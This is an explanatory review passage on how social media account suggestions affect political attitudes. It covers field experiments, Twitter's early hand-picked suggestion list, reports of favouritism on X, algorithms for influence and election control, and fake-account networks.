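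Random suggestions have a similar drawback. They kept polarization low in Dantas Franco and colleagues' model, but the researchers doubted that any platform would adopt them, because users would find them of little use. In their summary of the 2021 study, Santos and colleagues called for research on suggestions that are useful, likely to be accepted and able to reduce polarization.

Even if A accepts the suggestion, the new tie may not help, because the formula that ranks D first for A assumes that friends always pull each other's opinions closer. If D's posts instead push A's opinion further away, the greedy algorithm will have suggested the friend she disagrees with most.

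## What field experiments find about political attitudes

Opinion models make different predictions about whether D's posts will draw A towards his views or push her further away if she follows him. Experiments with real users can test this, although most change something other than the platform's account suggestions.

### The missing direct test

In a direct test of whether account suggestions change political attitudes, a platform would give randomly chosen groups of users different suggestions. Researchers would later ask everyone in those groups about their political views, including people who ignored the suggestions. Otherwise, they would be comparing people who are willing to follow a political opponent with people in general.

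No published experiment appears to have randomly varied account suggestions and then measured users' political opinions. Twitter and LinkedIn randomly varied their suggestions for millions of users, but the researchers measured activity on the platform and job moves, not opinions. Outsiders can't easily run such an experiment themselves. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that on most platforms outsiders cannot change the recommendation system, see what each user saw or find out how the system produced it. Platforms occasionally work with academics, but the platforms choose which ones. Bluesky is more open, because outsiders can build working parts of the service, including recommendation systems. A research team could in principle use this to give volunteers different account suggestions and then survey them.

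The likely size of the effect is another obstacle. Researchers usually express effects on attitudes in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 s.d. takes someone from the exact middle of the population to a point above 54% of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a simple experiment with two equal groups needs about n people in each:

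$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

An experiment needs about 1,600 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations (s.d.). Suppose new suggestions change the contacts of only 10% of users, and those users' opinions move by 0.06 s.d. The average effect across all users is then 0.006 s.d., and detecting it requires about 440,000 survey answers per group. Most researchers therefore use a stronger push than a platform would, such as paying people to follow an account.

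*Me, My Echo Chamber, and I* (Gillani, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) came closest to the direct test. In summer 2017, about 93 politically active Twitter users explored a map of some 900 accounts that had discussed the 2016 US election. A randomly chosen group of 35 also received up to five suggestions of accounts from the opposing side. The researchers, not Twitter, chose the accounts that would most increase the political variety of the user's contacts.

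Seven of the 35 followed at least one suggested account. A week later, people in this group followed a slightly more balanced mix of left- and right-leaning accounts than people who had seen only an uncoloured map. The difference was 0.002 on a measure of balance that started at about 0.46, and it disappeared by the second week. Compared with seeing only a map coloured by ideology, receiving suggestions also seems to have made people less likely to think that most of their contacts shared their politics. There was weaker evidence that it made them less willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them.

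Only 53 people completed both the before and after surveys, and neither survey included questions about policy. The experiment therefore cannot show whether anyone's political opinions changed.

Many people may ignore a suggestion that does not suit them. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, ran advertisements on X that asked followers of prominent health-misinformation accounts to follow a better source. Half the advertisements promoted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and half promoted Those Nerdy Girls, a team of scientists who explain health research. Over three days in February 2025, about 1% of 28,582 exposures led to a click, which opened the promoted account's page with a follow button.

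Those Nerdy Girls gained about three followers from 14,471 exposures, a rate of 0.02%. The CDC did not share its follower list, so its gain is unknown. The experiment did not measure attitudes, but with so few new ties it could hardly have changed them. An advertisement is also a weaker prompt than a platform's suggestion, which often names a shared contact.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

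The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues varied the feed instead of the suggestions, but it measured follows, later messages and opinions. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people answered a second survey, and 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

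The study contains two experiments because some participants were already using the feed they were given. The first covers the 1,206 people who had been on the chronological feed and compares those who switched the algorithm on with those who stayed on that feed. The second covers the 3,759 who had been on the algorithmic feed and compares those who switched the algorithm off with those who kept it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers for political attitudes are shifts to the right.

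| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use of and engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

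Switching the algorithm on moved policy views to the right, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations for the combined measure. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching it on did not detectably change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects.

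Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists. It also promoted conservative posts much more than liberal ones. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might not change average opinion.

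The researchers could see whom 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Those who switched were also more likely to follow conservative activists, while follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly.

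These follows affected what people would see without the algorithm. At the end of the study, a browser extension recorded both feeds for 599 participants, whichever feed they had been using. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, conservative accounts wrote 24% of the posts in the chronological feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on, compared with about 15% for those who had not. Since that feed contains only posts from followed accounts, the algorithm's choice of posts cannot explain the difference. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. The sample was small, and the true increase could be anywhere from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points.

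It is less clear how much the new ties contributed to the change in opinions, because people on the algorithmic feed saw posts from strangers as well as from accounts they had newly followed. If only the extra 3.7% who followed a conservative account had changed their views, they would each have had to move by more than three standard deviations to produce an average shift of 0.12, which is implausible. Others may have already followed conservative accounts and added more, but the recommended posts themselves probably had an effect too.

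Gauthier and colleagues argue that switching the algorithm off did not change political attitudes because long-time users of the algorithmic feed had already followed the activists it promoted, and kept seeing their posts after the switch. This would also explain why an earlier experiment that gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed found no effect on attitudes. But nobody in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off. The evidence that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts comes from participants who had not used it before the study, while the evidence that follows persist comes from participants who had. Opinions could also persist even if people stopped seeing the posts that formed them.

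Critics often point out that the two groups had already chosen their feeds. This choice cannot have produced the 0.12 shift, because the researchers assigned feeds at random within the group, but it could explain why the two groups responded differently. Users of the chronological feed had deliberately switched from the default, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news.

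In reply, Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's age, education and other characteristics, and the results held. They also used these characteristics to predict which feed each person would have chosen, and found that people's responses did not differ with the predicted choice. They accept that these checks cannot rule out an effect of traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control. The reply makes age or education an unlikely explanation, but it leaves open whether the default users, who were three-quarters of the sample, would have shifted as much when they first encountered the algorithm.

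The experiment also provides little evidence about suggestion boxes. Participants followed these accounts after using a feed, where they could judge an account by its posts. Someone who follows an account from the "Who to Follow" box may know much less about it and may lose interest sooner.

### Urging people to follow creators

Another experiment asked people directly to follow particular accounts. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, the researchers encouraged randomly chosen groups to follow five creators of one kind:

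| Kind of creator | Content |
|---|---|
| Mostly political | News and politics, often with progressive partisan commentary |
| Mostly apolitical | Topics such as food or humour, with occasional progressive-minded videos on policy |
| Non-political | Almost no politics, as a comparison |

A machine-learning program chose the five creators who best matched each person's interests and preferred platforms. This resembles how platforms suggest accounts, although the program had only 20 creators of each kind to choose from.

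The researchers also varied the incentives they offered. Some people received only the recommendations, some also received a dollar for each confirmed follow, and others could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators. The quiz questions covered non-political content, so nobody earned money by learning a political message.

Recommendations alone increased viewing modestly, while the quizzes increased it much more. People who took the quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos by each of their creators and spent about 10% more time on social media than the control group. Chmel and colleagues therefore based their main analysis of attitudes on the quiz groups. Their results show how regularly watching a suggested creator can affect people's views, but not whether the suggestion alone would change them. If recommendations alone produced a tenth as much viewing as the quizzes, and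 the effect on attitudes shrank in proportion, that effect would be about 0.01 standard deviations, far too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

In the quiz groups, both kinds of progressive-minded creators moved policy views to the left. Around the election, the difference from the group with non-political creators was about 0.1 standard deviations. Part of this gap arose because that comparison group moved to the right. The researchers think the quizzes led that group's members to use social media more at a time when right-leaning content was prominent. This suggests that following an account can change what people see beyond that account's posts.

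The differences in survey answers were smaller by January 2025. But when participants chose which causes should receive donations, those who had followed progressive-minded creators still favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than the comparison groups did (about 0.15 standard deviations). Those who followed mostly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. None of the groups became detectably more likely to vote, protest or take part in politics in other ways.

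Mostly apolitical creators changed policy views about as much as mostly political ones did, although they made far fewer political videos. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and the effects were largest among people who felt a connection to the creators they followed. A suggestion to follow a cook or a comedian can therefore have political effects. Duskin and colleagues' audit of Twitter would have missed these effects, because it counted accounts that seldom retweeted political influencers as neutral.

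Chmel and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be too low for ordinary followers, who choose creators themselves and so feel closer to them. But the estimates could just as well be too high, because ordinary followers have no quiz to prepare for and may watch fewer videos or stop after a week.

### Following the other side

Both experiments moved people in the direction of the content they saw. The results are less consistent when the content comes from political opponents. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) found that news from the other side reduced dislike of the opposing party but did not change opinions on political issues.

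The experiment began in early 2018 with a survey of 37,494 American Facebook users. Near the end of the survey, Levy randomly offered some participants up to four liberal news outlets to follow, such as MSNBC, and others up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. A control group received no offer. To follow an outlet, people pressed the same "Like Page" button that appears when Facebook suggests a page. They received no payment. Facebook's algorithm then decided which of the outlets' posts they saw.

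Of the people offered outlets from their own side, 59% subscribed to at least one, compared with 48% of those offered outlets from the other side. These rates are far above the 0.02% for Those Nerdy Girls, partly because Levy's participants had already agreed to take part in a study. Only about 4% of the people who saw his recruitment advertisements finished the first survey. If everyone who finished had received an offer and half had accepted, about 2% of those who saw the advertisements would have subscribed, which is still about 90 times the rate in Kurek and colleagues' experiment. Levy's outlets were also well known, and people were more likely to subscribe to outlets they recognized.

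About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. Affective polarization was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people who had received offers from the other political side than among those who had received offers from their own. This average includes people who turned the offers down. Only about half had accepted, so Levy estimated an effect about twice as large, 0.06 standard deviations, for people who subscribed.

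The survey also asked people to rate both parties from 0 to 100. For subscribers, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by about one point. In national surveys, this gap grew by 4 to 11 points from 1996 to 2016, depending on the sample. An index of 20 questions about political issues and public figures showed no clear difference between people who received liberal offers and those who received conservative ones.

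The offers changed which news sites people visited, as well as which headlines they saw. In the first two weeks, the difference in political slant between the sites visited by the liberal-offer and conservative-offer groups was 14% as large as the usual difference between the sites liberals and conservatives visit. Facebook showed subscribers fewer posts from outlets that opposed their views than from outlets that shared them, which probably limited the effect on attitudes.

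Because this comparison is between two kinds of news, it is weaker evidence about the effect of following opponents rather than nobody new. Levy also compared each group with the control group, and the results suggest that news from the other side caused most of the difference. But 49% of the control group completed the second survey, compared with 46% of the other groups, which could have distorted the comparison.

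Bail and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in an earlier experiment, in which they paid Twitter users to follow automated accounts that reposted messages from the other political side. According to Levy, the messages came from elected officials, opinion leaders, campaign groups and media organizations. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* treats exposure to opposing views on Twitter as a cause of greater polarization and cites Levy's result as evidence against this pattern.

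The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Levy's participants chose among large news outlets and could ignore their posts. The automated accounts on Twitter included messages from politicians, which may irritate opponents more than news reports do. Payment may also have kept the Twitter participants from skipping posts or unfollowing the accounts. A platform's suggestions are closer to Levy's offers in this respect, because users can unfollow an account they dislike. No experiment has separated these explanations by offering posts from the same accounts with and without payment.

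### Removing accounts

Researchers can also test how following an account affects people by having them unfollow it. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* describes two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, on the effects of following or unfollowing highly partisan influencers. Rewarding Twitter users for unfollowing such accounts improved their feelings towards the opposing party by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months. These users also engaged with more accurate news and were more satisfied with their feeds.

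A percentage is hard to compare with effects in standard deviations. A rating 23.5% higher than the control group's would be about 25 out of 100 if the control group rated the other party at 20, and about 49 if it rated the other party at 40. Either increase would be much larger than the change Levy found.

The result fits the idea that following an account has lasting effects because its posts keep reaching the follower. Suggesting a partisan influencer would not necessarily do as much harm, because the researchers picked especially partisan accounts that participants had already chosen to follow. Many people would decline a suggestion to follow the same accounts, or would rarely see their posts.

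Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026), in *The Elite Effect*, made a similar change without altering whom participants followed. Their app hid political leaders' posts from participants' X feeds, which made participants less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share content from unreliable sources. This suggests that a few prominent accounts can influence what people believe, although beliefs about facts differ from attitudes to policy or parties.

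### Changing the posts but not the ties

Experiments that change a user's feed but not their contacts provide more evidence about how messages affect opinions. Researchers ran the largest of these on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. In one, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users.

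Participants saw more from sources that did not share their politics and less uncivil language. But the change had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitude measures the researchers had specified in advance, including affective polarization and how extreme people's views were. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three other experiments from the same project. These limited reshared posts, removed political advertisements or brought back the chronological feed, and none changed polarization either.

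These results weaken the claim that surrounding people with like-minded contacts is enough to polarize them, at least over a few months. They don't show what happens when someone first acquires those contacts, since most participants had probably used Facebook for years before the study. In that respect, they resemble the long-time users of X's algorithm whose views stayed the same when they switched it off.

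Later experiments changed the feed without the platform's help and did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Seeing more or fewer of these posts shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This experiment targeted hostility, while the Facebook experiment reduced all content from like-minded sources, including family news and holiday photos.

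Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. For up to six months, their browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to the feeds of people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer. One ranking promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added articles from reliable news organizations. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their normal feeds.

On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 points out of 100. They had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The extension did not work on phones, so participants could still see their usual feeds there. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform made the same change for everyone.

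### How the effects compare

The table covers the main experiments that measured political attitudes. A dash means that the measure is not among the study's headline results.

| Experiment | What changed | Duration | Policy views | Feelings towards the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Algorithmic feed instead of chronological | 7 weeks | 0.12 s.d. to the right | No detectable change |
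| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Chronological feed instead of algorithmic | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Chmel and colleagues, with quizzes | Five progressive-minded creators to follow | About 5 months | About 0.1 s.d. to the left | More favourable to Democrats |
| Levy | News from the other side instead of one's own | 2 months | No detectable change | Dislike 0.03 s.d. lower |
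| Unfollowing experiments | Fewer highly partisan influencers | At least 6 months | – | 23.5% warmer towards the other party |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 2020 election period | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile posts | 10 days | – | 2 points out of 100 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | – | Polarization 0.03 s.d. lower |

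The largest shifts in policy views came from a steady supply of content that leaned one way. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that views on current events change more easily than party loyalty or dislike of the other side, which people form over many years. That would explain why their participants changed their minds about Ukraine but not about the parties. Levy found the opposite pattern, with a small change in feelings and none in opinions. People can understand why opponents hold a view without agreeing with it, and news outlets from the other side may explain that view better than they persuade people to adopt it.

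Longer experiments did not produce consistently larger effects. Piccardi and colleagues found about as large a change in ten days as Stray and colleagues did over several months. The two teams changed the feed in different ways, so this comparison does not show that effects stop growing. Still, multiplying a ten-day effect is not a safe way to estimate the effect over a year.

How strongly the experiments encouraged people to view content matters more when applying these results to account suggestions. Chmel and colleagues' figure of 0.1 s.d. depends on quizzes that kept people watching, and Levy's 0.06 s.d. applies only to people who accepted an offer. If 3% of users accepted a suggestion and it changed their attitudes by 0.06 s.d., the average effect on everyone who saw it would be about 0.002 s.d. A platform makes many suggestions to each user, so the total effect could be larger, but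 suggestions of accounts with opposing views could partly cancel each other out.

Small effects on individuals can also add up in ways that these experiments miss. Tom Cunningham, a former economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, makes this argument in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* about the 2020 experiments. He puts their effects on affective polarization at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 1.1 standard deviations across the United States over 40 years. But the experiments changed individuals' feeds but not those of their friends and families, and they lasted only a short time. He estimates that the combined effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times as large as the experiments would show.

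Twenty times 0.03 s.d. is 0.6 s.d., or about half of the rise in polarization. Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of the rise, because polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and has not risen in the same way in other countries. His multiplier is a rough judgement about social media as a whole. Nobody has measured a multiplier for account suggestions, although their effects on opinion could also spread through reposts to people who never received the suggestions.

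## How operators and outsiders can steer suggestions on purpose

Before Twitter had an algorithm for suggesting accounts, its employees chose them by hand. Its Suggested User List appeared in January 2009, and a similar list had existed in the site's early days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Calm down! Twitter’s featured-users list has been there since the beginning* (2009). By that autumn, the Suggested User List held about 500 accounts. Twitter picked 20 at random for each new user, who could reject them or add others.

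Twitter co-founder Biz Stone and a handful of colleagues decided who was on its suggested users list. In the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter’s ‘suggested users’ get mammoth boost from new feature* (2009), he compared the list to "staff picks at your local bookstore". The podcaster Leo Laporte had recently been one of Twitter's five most popular users but had fallen to 27th place. He found it a little worrying that Twitter could alter the whole system with such a simple change.

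### The California governor's race

*Twitter user list favors Dems in Calif. gov race* (Associated Press, October 2009) reported that Twitter's list of suggested accounts included two Democrats likely to run for governor of California, Gavin Newsom and Jerry Brown, but none of the three Republican candidates. Newsom had 1.2 million followers and Brown 960,000, while each of the Republicans had fewer than 5,000.

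Twitter said it chose users who posted often and engaged with their followers. Brown was a poor fit, since he had posted less than any other hopeful and had not declared his candidacy. But the list also included well-known Republicans, such as John McCain and the sitting governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger. Twitter's employees clearly chose the accounts deliberately, but there is no proof that they meant to help the Democrats. They may have picked famous names without thinking about the election.

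Within three weeks of the report, Twitter added the three Republicans. Thompson (2009), in *Twitter to overhaul user list seen as partisan*, gives their follower counts before and after:

| Politician | Followers before | Followers after | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg Whitman (Republican) | 4,160 | Nearly 61,000 | 57,000 |
| Tom Campbell (Republican) | 1,660 | 57,500 | 56,000 |
| Steve Poizner (Republican) | Nearly 2,600 | 56,500 | 54,000 |
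| Jerry Brown (Democrat, already listed) | 960,000 | 1 million | 40,000 |

The three Republicans gained almost the same number of followers, although Whitman had started with more than twice as many as Campbell. The blogger Anil Dash, who was also on the list, typically gained about 100 followers an hour, or about 50,000 in three weeks. The similar gains for a blogger and three politicians suggest that nearly all the new followers came from the list.

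These followers paid little attention to Dash. In *Life on the List* (2009), Dash estimates that he had about ten times as many followers as he would have had without the list, but replies and reposts did not increase. A typical link he posted got between 250 and 500 clicks both before and after he joined the list. This is one person's account, and most of the new followers had only just joined Twitter. Still, it is a reason not to treat follower counts as a measure of influence. Newsom left the race that autumn despite having more than a million followers.

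California's campaign watchdog planned hearings on social media, partly to consider whether candidates should have to report a place on Twitter's Suggested User List as a contribution. In November 2009, Twitter co-founder Biz Stone announced that a more automated system would replace the list, and Twitter launched "Who to Follow" in summer 2010.

### Paid places

Some people tried to buy a place on the list. The internet executive Jason Calacanis offered Twitter $120,000 for one year or $500,000 for three, and Twitter declined. At the rate Dash gained followers, a year on the list would have brought Calacanis about 876,000 followers for 14 cents each. He later told the Associated Press that a place was worth two or three times what he had offered.

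Twitter later sold labelled places among its suggestions. According to Gupta and colleagues, the software that analysed the follow network for "Who to Follow" also supported promoted products. Paid promotion is deliberate steering, but users can see from the label that someone has paid, and researchers can use it to separate these accounts from ordinary suggestions, as Duskin and colleagues did in their audit.

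Paying for placement does not guarantee followers, as Kurek and colleagues' advertisements on X showed. A platform's owner may also have little reason to buy advertisements on it. Fortune (2024) reports that America PAC, the political group that X's owner, Elon Musk, set up to support Donald Trump, spent only 4% of its social media advertising budget on X, and suggests that this could simply be because Musk can reach users there for free.

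### Reports of favouritism on X

In October 2024, The Wall Street Journal published a test of what X showed new users. The newspaper used 14 accounts and chose non-political interests for them, such as cooking and sports, according to the Washington Examiner's *X algorithm shows users political content whether they want it or not*. The accounts still received political posts, which leaned towards Trump. X often suggested Musk as the first account to follow, and his posts appeared at the top of the accounts' feeds more than anyone else's.

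The test is good evidence that X gave Musk a prominent place, but it does not show why. He had more followers than anyone else on X, so a system that suggests popular accounts to newcomers would also put him first. An instruction to promote him would be more direct evidence of intent. Fortune describes an apparent change to X's code that exempted Musk's posts from the filters that normally match posts to users' interests. If that report is right, someone at X deliberately favoured him in the feed, but not necessarily in the account suggestions.

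The timing of a change in engagement can also raise suspicion that a platform has altered its system. The Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic examined engagement with posts on X in 2024, both for Musk and for a group of political accounts. Tech Policy Press reports that the analysis of political accounts covered 56,184 posts and found a change in engagement around July 14. Musk had endorsed Trump the day before, but Trump had also survived an assassination attempt that day, and the resulting interest in politics could explain at least part of the change. The evidence of favouritism was weaker for Republicans as a group than for Musk's own account, and Republican accounts had been getting more views even before July. Graham and Andrejevic write that outsiders cannot know for certain whether X changed its system to boost its owner.

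Other complaints are about being unable to follow an account at all. The Nightly's *Elon Musk’s X accused of bias after pro-Harris accounts labelled as ‘spam’* describes how a Democratic congressman called for an investigation into reports that X had temporarily blocked some users from following Kamala Harris's campaign. A politically motivated block could explain these reports, but so could an automatic limit on sudden bursts of follows.

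Conservatives have made the opposite complaint. *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* (Schneider, 2025), published on the conservative site NewsBusters, claims that X still favours Democrats in Congress. The two sides may be measuring different things, such as total views, views per follower or the accounts suggested to newcomers. A platform could favour different parties on different measures.

Users' own behaviour can also skew results. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research suggesting that X's feed promotes such content because users reply to argue with it. The effect was stronger for left-leaning users, which could look like political favouritism even if nobody at X intended it. Software faults are another possible cause. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reports that in July 2026 X fixed an error that may have filled users'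 feeds with accounts they did not follow.

### Choosing ties to spread a message

Computer scientists have studied how an operator could choose new ties to spread a message as widely as possible. Many use the independent-cascade model, which *Recommending links through influence maximization* (D'Angelo, Severini and Velaj, 2017) applies to link recommendation. In this model, a few source accounts start with the message. Once a user has the message, they get one chance to pass it to each contact who doesn't have it, and each tie has its own probability of success. The process ends when nobody new receives the message.

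The operator can add a limited number of new ties, each connecting a source to a user who does not already follow it. Suppose the source is Gil and the operator can persuade two people to follow him. Each tie has a 50% chance of passing on the message. Ana has six followers. Ben has five, all of whom also follow Ana. Chloe has four, none of whom follow Ana or Ben.

| New follower of Gil | Average number of people reached | Extra people reached if Ana already follows Gil |
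|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.00 | – |
| Ben | 1.75 | 1.44 |
| Chloe | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Ana receives the message half the time, and each of her six followers receives it a quarter of the time, so a tie to her reaches 0.5 + 6 × 0.25 = 2 people on average. A greedy method adds her first. It then recalculates and picks Chloe over Ben, because Ben's followers may already have heard the message from Ana. A method that picked the people with the most followers would choose Ana and Ben and reach slightly fewer people.

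The greedy method carries a guarantee because a tie to a source never adds more after other such ties than it would have added before them. If the budget is k ties, at least one of the ties in the best possible set must close at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the current reach and the best reach. The greedy method picks a tie at least as good, so after k steps

$$\text{greedy reach}\geq\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k\right]\times\text{best reach}$$

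With two ties, the method achieves at least 75% of the best reach. As the number of ties grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In practice, a program estimates the reach by simulating the cascade many times, which lowers the guarantee slightly. *Link Recommendation to Augment Influence Diffusion with Provable Guarantees* (2024) proves that a better general guarantee is NP-hard to achieve, so no efficient method is likely to offer one.

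The guarantee depends on every new tie starting at a source. Suppose the operator can add ties anywhere, and the only way to reach a large group is to add two missing ties, one from Gil to Dev and one from Dev to Eva. The tie from Dev to Eva adds nothing until Gil is connected to Dev, so a greedy method may overlook it, even though it would then add a great deal. Castiglioni, Gatti and colleagues (2019) proved in *Election Manipulation on Social Networks* that when an operator has a limited budget and can add ties away from the sources, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best reach, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have answers that are easy to check but no efficient general solution.

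Corò, D'Angelo and Velaj tested the greedy method in simulations (*Recommending Links to Maximize the Influence in Social Networks*, 2019). They chose 0.1% of users at random as sources and added an average of two ties per source. On a network of 7,115 Wikipedia users, the average reach rose from 10 people to 333. With a different rule for how messages spread, it rose from 9 to 121. The method did better than choosing ties by Jaccard similarity, Adamic-Adar or popularity.

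The researchers wanted to help less popular users find an audience, but an operator could use the same method to promote a favoured politician. The size of the gain depends on the researchers' assumptions. They picked message sources at random, so most were obscure accounts with plenty of room to gain reach, and they used a formula to set the chance that a user passes on a message instead of measuring it on a platform.

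### Elections in theory

*Recommending Links to Control Elections via Social Influence* (Corò, D'Angelo and Velaj, 2019) models an election in which each voter ranks the candidates and votes for their favourite. Anyone who receives the campaign's message moves its candidate up one place, so the message wins a vote only from someone who had ranked that candidate second.

In an example with five voters and three candidates, all five rank candidate B first. Two voters rank the campaign's candidate, A, second, and the other three rank A last. If the campaign's message reaches the two who rank A second, they switch to A, and B's lead shrinks from five votes to one. Reaching the other three would change no votes, because A would only rise to second place. The operator therefore needs to know voters' preferences as well as their contacts. Even the best choice of ties cannot make A win this election.

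Corò and colleagues proved that a greedy method achieves at least about 21% of the largest possible improvement in A's margin. That guarantee is one-third of the one for spreading a message, because the method counts the votes A gains and ignores which rival loses them.

*Recommending Links to Control Elections via Social Influence* also reports simulations with two, five and ten candidates. On the Wikipedia network, the greedy method turned an average deficit of 32 votes into a lead of 681 with two candidates, but only 49 with ten. With two candidates, everyone who opposes A ranks A second, so moving A up one place wins their vote, but with ten, most opponents rank A too low for that. Choosing ties by Jaccard similarity improved the two-candidate result only about a ninth as much as the greedy method did.

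Castiglioni and colleagues consider an operator who wants candidate A to win and can add or remove any number of ties between users. With two candidates and a single message in favour of A, the operator can simply connect everyone. With three candidates, spreading a message to everyone can backfire. A message favouring C helps A if it persuades B's supporters, but harms A if it persuades A's own. If the message can reach B's supporters only through A's, the operator must find a small group of A's supporters who can pass it on to all of B's.

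Castiglioni, Ferraioli and Gatti (2020) proved in *Election Control in Social Networks via Edge Addition or Removal* that, apart from simple cases, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best improvement unless P = NP. In some of the networks they constructed, it is hard even to tell whether any new ties would help candidate A. Knowing the best solution for an almost identical network does not remove the difficulty. The researchers regard these results as good news for democracy.

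But the proofs concern the hardest possible networks. Real ones may be easier to manipulate, and a campaign in a close race may need only a small improvement. *Controlling Elections through Social Influence* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2017) studies campaigns that choose which users first receive a message instead of adding ties. In experiments, its approximate methods often came close to the best result. *Manipulating an Election in Social Networks Through Edge Addition* (Auletta and Ferraioli, 2019) uses a different model of how voters influence one another. It presents a method that can make a chosen candidate win by adding a limited number of ties, under mild conditions on the network and voters' rankings.

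A bigger obstacle in practice is that these models assume the operator has information and power it would not have. They assume it knows how likely each person is to pass on the message and, in the election models, how each voter ranks the candidates. They also assume that every tie it suggests will form. In the example with Gil, if Ana has a 5% chance of accepting the suggestion and Chloe has a 20% chance, suggesting Gil to Ana reaches 0.1 people on average and suggesting him to Chloe reaches 0.3, so the operator should suggest Gil to Chloe first. The greedy guarantee still holds if the operator knows these acceptance rates, but the campaign reaches far fewer people than it would if everyone accepted.

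Corò and colleagues also assume in their election model that the message always helps the candidate and that no rival campaign responds, but some real recipients will ignore a message or turn against the candidate. One-way follows can shift the average opinion in theory, but neither that result nor the election models show that a platform has changed an election by suggesting accounts.

### Fake accounts and coordinated following

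Outsiders can try to fake the signals that a suggestion system uses. Accounts under common control can all follow the same target to make it look popular, and follow one another to look like a community. This works best against systems that favor accounts with many followers. If 1,000 fake accounts follow Gil, but Ana and her contacts follow none of them, the fake accounts create no new friend-of-friend path from Ana to Gil. To influence her suggestions that way, they must first get Ana or her contacts to follow them.

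In Boshmaf and colleagues' eight-week experiment on Facebook, up to 80% of people who shared many friends with a fake account accepted its friend request. A shared contact also made users on X more likely to connect with Mosleh and colleagues' bots. Neither experiment measured how often the platform then suggested the fake accounts to other people, so they show that users are vulnerable to fake accounts but not how easily outsiders can manipulate the suggestion system.

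Language models make it easier to write convincing posts for fake accounts. In *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The accounts formed a dense cluster, replying to and reposting one another. The researchers found them because some had accidentally posted the model's standard refusals, so more careful operators would have escaped notice. The study shows that AI-run accounts can act as a group, but it did not test whether Twitter suggested them to other users.

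Platforms can respond by removing fake accounts or giving their follows less weight. A random walk that starts from accounts the platform trusts will seldom reach a group of fake accounts that few real people follow, but this defence weakens as more real people follow them. Basing suggestions on recent interactions instead of follows also makes manipulation harder, although AI-run accounts can easily interact with one another.

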